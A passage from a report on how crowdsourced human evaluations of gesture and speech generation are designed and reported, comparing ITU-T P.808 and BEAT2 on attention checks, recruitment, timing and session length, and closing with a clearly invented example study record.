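The open-source software automates many of the experimenter's decisions. One script produces the page that listeners see and the settings for a second script, which processes their answers. The second script accepts a submission only if the listener played every clip to the end, passed the earphone check and answered the trapping question correctly. It uses the ratings only if the listener also passed the room test and the gold question, and if the ratings vary enough. The variation rule suits recordings that differ widely in quality.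 In a gesture study of nearly equal systems, it could exclude careful raters who gave similar scores because the clips were similar.

Experimenters can still change the number of recordings per task and the time before a room test expires. Two studies that name the same software may therefore have sessions of different lengths, and readers could learn this only from the configuration file.

Naderi and Cutler's software also departs from the standard by moving the qualification questions into the first rating task, which made data collection four to five times faster. They argued that the two-stage design depends on a limited group being available and does not guarantee that the final participants represent the intended population. But their design replaces random invitations with first-come, first-served entry, which favours people who are already looking for work. They did not compare the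 scores from the two designs.

The published software relied on Amazon Mechanical Turk's system for showing tasks and paying people, so nobody can run it as described now that Amazon has closed the site. The rules in the standard can be used on another platform.

### The BEAT2 appendix and its data

The BEAT2 protocol gives the most detail about what raters see. Nagy and colleagues chose 108 clips of complete sentences, with four clips for most speakers and eight for the two with the best recordings. They excluded clips with serious motion-capture faults, which would have lowered the score of real motion. In every video, a white mask covers the face and the frame ends at about the knees. This crop hides the feet, which often slide or sink into the floor in generated motion, because raters might otherwise judge those faults instead of the gestures.

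The BEAT2 protocol also fixes the wording of the questions, the five response options and the way votes count. A clear preference counts as two wins, a slight preference as one, and a tie as half a win for each side. Another team could get a different result from the same votes by ignoring this rule. Suppose system A receives 30 clear and 30 slight preferences, and system B receives 10 clear and 30 slight ones. Under this rule, A wins 64% of the weighted votes, a lead of 102 Elo points. If every preference counted equally, A would win 60% and lead by 70 points.

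Nagy and colleagues have released the votes, more than 750 videos and the script that renders them. Other researchers can therefore show the same videos to new raters, recalculate the scores, and find mistakes in the analysis more easily than from the appendix alone. The videos do not help reconstruct how the raters were recruited.

Nagy and colleagues "do not aim to standardise" recruitment, because it may depend heavily on the setting. In their own studies, they recruited on Prolific from six English-speaking countries, required English as a first language and paid £5.25 for about 25 minutes. Nobody could take part in the same study twice, but people could join both the realism study and the speech-fit study.

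The two studies had identical eligibility rules but drew different mixes of raters. People in the UK made up 21% of the 336 raters in the realism study and 40% of the 311 in the speech-fit study, while the US share fell from 60% to 50%. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large change in the UK share. Different launch hours could explain it, but the description of recruitment gives no dates or hours. If British and American raters have different tastes, a change like this between two rounds of a leaderboard could affect the rankings.

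In 2024, Nagy and colleagues planned to include instructions on what time of day to launch a study, but the published protocol's section on running a study contains none. In *About the Leaderboard*, on the project's website, GENEA promises developers results within two to four weeks of submission and free software for repeating the studies, but gives no rules for launch times, attention checks or recruitment.

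The appendix is also slightly unclear about session length. It describes 25 screens that produce 25 votes, plus four attention checks, so a full session seems to have 29 screens. Raters may skip up to three screens, which would leave 22 votes, yet the appendix gives the range as 23 to 25. These differences hardly matter for the published ranking, but another team repeating the study would have to guess the correct numbers or ask for them.

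The table compares the two protocols on the four details. The P.808 column follows Naderi and Cutler's account of the standard and their software.

| Detail | ITU-T P.808 and its software | BEAT2 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Trapping and gold questions, with separate rules for rejecting a submission and for leaving out its ratings | Four instructed-response checks at set points; one failure removes a rater's votes and two also cost the payment |
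| Recruitment | Tests of hearing and equipment, and questions about language and background; the standard then invites qualified people at random, while the software admits them as they arrive | No rule; the organisers report their own choices |
| Time of the study | No launch hour mentioned; room tests expire after a set interval | No rule |
| Length | Typically 12 recordings per task, which the experimenter can change; people can do several tasks | 25 screens suggested, about 25 minutes |

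P.808 controls the listener's hearing and surroundings far more closely, while BEAT2 has a more definite session length. Neither column specifies when to open a study. ITU-T's 2018 report on crowdsourcing confirms its methods only for images, speech and video that people judge passively, and offers no guidance for interactive media. It therefore covers ratings of recorded gesture clips but not of live conversations with an animated character.

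### Forms and checklists

A reporting form gives every experimenter the same questions so that readers can compare the answers, but it sets no rules for the study. The most detailed example is the Human Evaluation Datasheet, developed for studies of computer-generated text. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) presents the third version, an online form with sections on resources, systems, raters and study design, the qualities judged, and ethics.

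The form covers the four details unevenly:

- **Attention checks.** It asks which kinds of quality control the experimenter used and how each one worked. However, it tells experimenters to leave excluded people out of the number of raters, and it has no separate question about how many they excluded.
- **Recruitment.** It asks how the experimenter found the raters, whether they were paid and what else is known about them. The payment question does not ask for the amount.
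- **Time.** It asks whether raters had to work at a specific time or finish within a limit. An experimenter who opened a study at 3 a.m. and let people start whenever they liked could answer this accurately without mentioning the hour.
- **Length.** It asks whether raters had to finish in one sitting, but the part on raters and study design has no question about how long a session lasted or how many items each person judged.

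An experimenter could add all of this in the text boxes, but two people completing the form for the same study might add different facts.

Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before a study starts and depositing it with the study plan. Afterwards, the experimenter updates it with anything that had to change, such as the number of raters, so readers can compare the two versions and see how the study departed from its plan. The form exports its answers as a data file, so software can compare an original study with its repeat. The online tool counts blank fields but cannot check whether the answers are true.

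Shimorina and Belz (2022), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet*, called the work of completing an earlier version of the form "substantial". Belz and Thomson agree that filling in the form is a burden, especially the first time, but say that it gets considerably easier with practice.

Shorter checklists require less information. Cooper and colleagues list the minimum that a paper on synthetic speech should report: the numbers of listeners, samples and ratings, the question, the scale and the statistical test. It includes none of the four details. Elsewhere, they ask for an adequate description of the listeners and note that online studies may need to screen them. A paper could meet the minimum without giving another team enough information to recruit a comparable group.

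### What papers leave out

The largest study of reporting covers text generation. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers published at leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. They recorded which of 20 facts about its human evaluation each paper reported. Even incomplete information counted. Half of the papers reported seven facts or fewer, and none reported all 20.

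| What the paper reported | Share of the 284 papers |
|---|---|
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Any facts about who the raters were | 71% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Any procedure to ensure quality | 22% |
| Rules on who could take part | 14% |
| Removal of poor data, for example by attention checks | 6% |

The coders looked for rules on who could take part only in papers that named a recruitment platform. About 40% of those papers gave any. None of the 20 facts concerned the time of day or the length of a session, so the study does not measure how often papers report either.

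The 6% figure may understate how often crowdsourced studies used attention checks. Some researchers may have used checks without mentioning them, and many of the 284 papers did not use a crowd. Among the papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three, and some used students, experts or the papers' own authors. Three colleagues who rate texts together have no recruitment platform to report and little need for an attention check. A fairer rate for online studies would leave such papers out.

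Mei and colleagues also used a language model to extract the same facts from the rest of a larger set of 1,891 papers, but this adds little about the four details. On 125 papers that people had already coded, the model was right 71% of the time about the recruitment platform and 58% about quality procedures, both below the researchers' own threshold of 75%. It was right 90% of the time about the removal of poor data, but only about 6% of papers reported any, so always answering "no" would have been right about 94% of the time.

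Even careful reports can contain errors. Mei and colleagues offer a short description of their own study as a model for others, but it gives their coders' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, while the methods section gives it as 81%. Readers can notice the discrepancy only because the paper reports the figure twice.

The evidence on gestures is older and covers fewer studies. *A Review of Evaluation Practices of Gesture Generation in Embodied Conversational Agents* examined 22 studies in its main analysis, 19 of which took place in a laboratory. About half did not report age and gender, and six (27%) reported recruiting university students. The review proposed a checklist in response. Most of these studies took place before gesture researchers moved online, so their reporting is weak evidence of how papers now describe attention checks or launch times. The 2024 survey by Nagy and colleagues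 found similar gaps and is a better guide to current practice.

### Fixed rules or planned variation

The main argument for a fixed protocol is that it makes results comparable. If two teams use the same videos, question and pass rule, none of these can explain a difference between their results.

A fixed protocol can introduce the same bias in every run. Suppose the true gap between two systems is their average gap over all reasonable ways of running the study. In this invented example, the choice of protocol typically moves the measured gap by 0.10 points, and chance moves it by another 0.05 in each run.

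| Ten runs | Typical difference between two runs | Typical error of the ten-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Same protocol every time | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| A different reasonable protocol each time | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The runs with a fixed protocol agree much better with one another, but their average is further from the truth. Extra runs reduce chance error but not the effect of the protocol. Cisco's two runs on Mechanical Turk followed this pattern.

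Variation has no such advantage for a developer who can run only one study. The typical error of a single run is about 0.11 points either way, and an unusual protocol makes the result harder to compare with other studies. Unplanned variation is worse, because if a team changes the platform, pay and session length together, nobody can tell which change affected the scores.

Whether a recruitment rule introduces bias also depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Recruiting only English speakers on Prolific is correct if the organisers want to know what those people prefer, but it introduces bias when a paper claims that viewers in general prefer one system. Writing down the intended audience before choosing a platform would settle part of the disagreement.

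Organisers have good reason to fix a benchmark's attention checks and session length, because changing them between rounds brings little benefit and makes the rounds harder to compare. They can also fix a staggered schedule, so that every run includes the variation in timing. Recruitment is harder to fix, because a rule that depends on one company can become impossible to follow. Organisers could keep one main source of raters and occasionally have a second group, from another platform or country, rate the same systems. They would then know how the two groups' scores compare before they had to switch.

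Organisers who fix a detail in advance still need to report it. The rule describes what they intended, but the report also has to include what happened, such as how many people failed an attention check or how long the places took to fill.

### A record of one study

The following record describes an invented study of motion realism. It compares seven generation systems and real motion on the 108 BEAT2 clips, using the published question and scoring rule. The attention-check rules, pay and number of rating screens follow Nagy and colleagues, and everything else is made up. The middle column lists what the organisers would deposit before the study, and the last column lists what they would add afterwards.

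| Detail | Fixed before the study | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Four extra screens, at positions 6, 12, 17 and 23 of 29. From the third second, text over one video asks for one of the five answers, drawn at random. One failure removes all of a rater's votes; two also cost the payment. | 322 people finished. 14 failed one check and 8 failed more, leaving 300. The organisers release scores with and without these 22 people. |
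| Recruitment | Prolific; 150 raters living in the UK and 150 in the US; aged 18 or over; English as a first language; desktop or laptop only; no minimum approval rate; nobody from an earlier round. Pay is £5.25. | All places filled. The organisers publish age and gender for each country. Median pay was £12.60 an hour. |
| Time | Twelve batches of 25 places. In each country, one batch opens at 10:00 and one at 19:00 on 3, 5 and 7 February 2026, by London or New York time. Each closes when full or after three hours. Replacements for excluded raters and unfilled places open at the same hour a week later. | The slowest batch took 95 minutes to fill. The 22 replacements took part between 10 and 14 February. Every vote has a start time and a position in the session. |
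| Length | One practice pair, then 25 rated pairs and the four checks, in one sitting of at most 60 minutes. Clips last 7 to 12 seconds, and raters must play both before answering. Each rater sees every system six or seven times, in a new random order. Three skips are allowed; a fourth ends the session. | Median time was 25 minutes, and nine in ten raters took between 16 and 41. Nine people left early; the organisers discarded their votes and reopened their places in the same batch. |

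The organisers would also archive the recruitment notice, the instructions, the study software with its settings, and the rule for choosing pairs. The BEAT2 study stopped collecting votes early for systems that were clearly separated from the rest. A team that does the same has to state its threshold for stopping, because it determines how many people see each system. The invented study has no early stopping, so it ends when 300 raters have passed every check.

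A second team could follow this record and note each change beside the original entry. For example, a team that could recruit only in the UK would enter 300 British raters and keep the London opening times. Readers could then compare its results with those from the first study's 150 British raters before asking whether anything else had changed.
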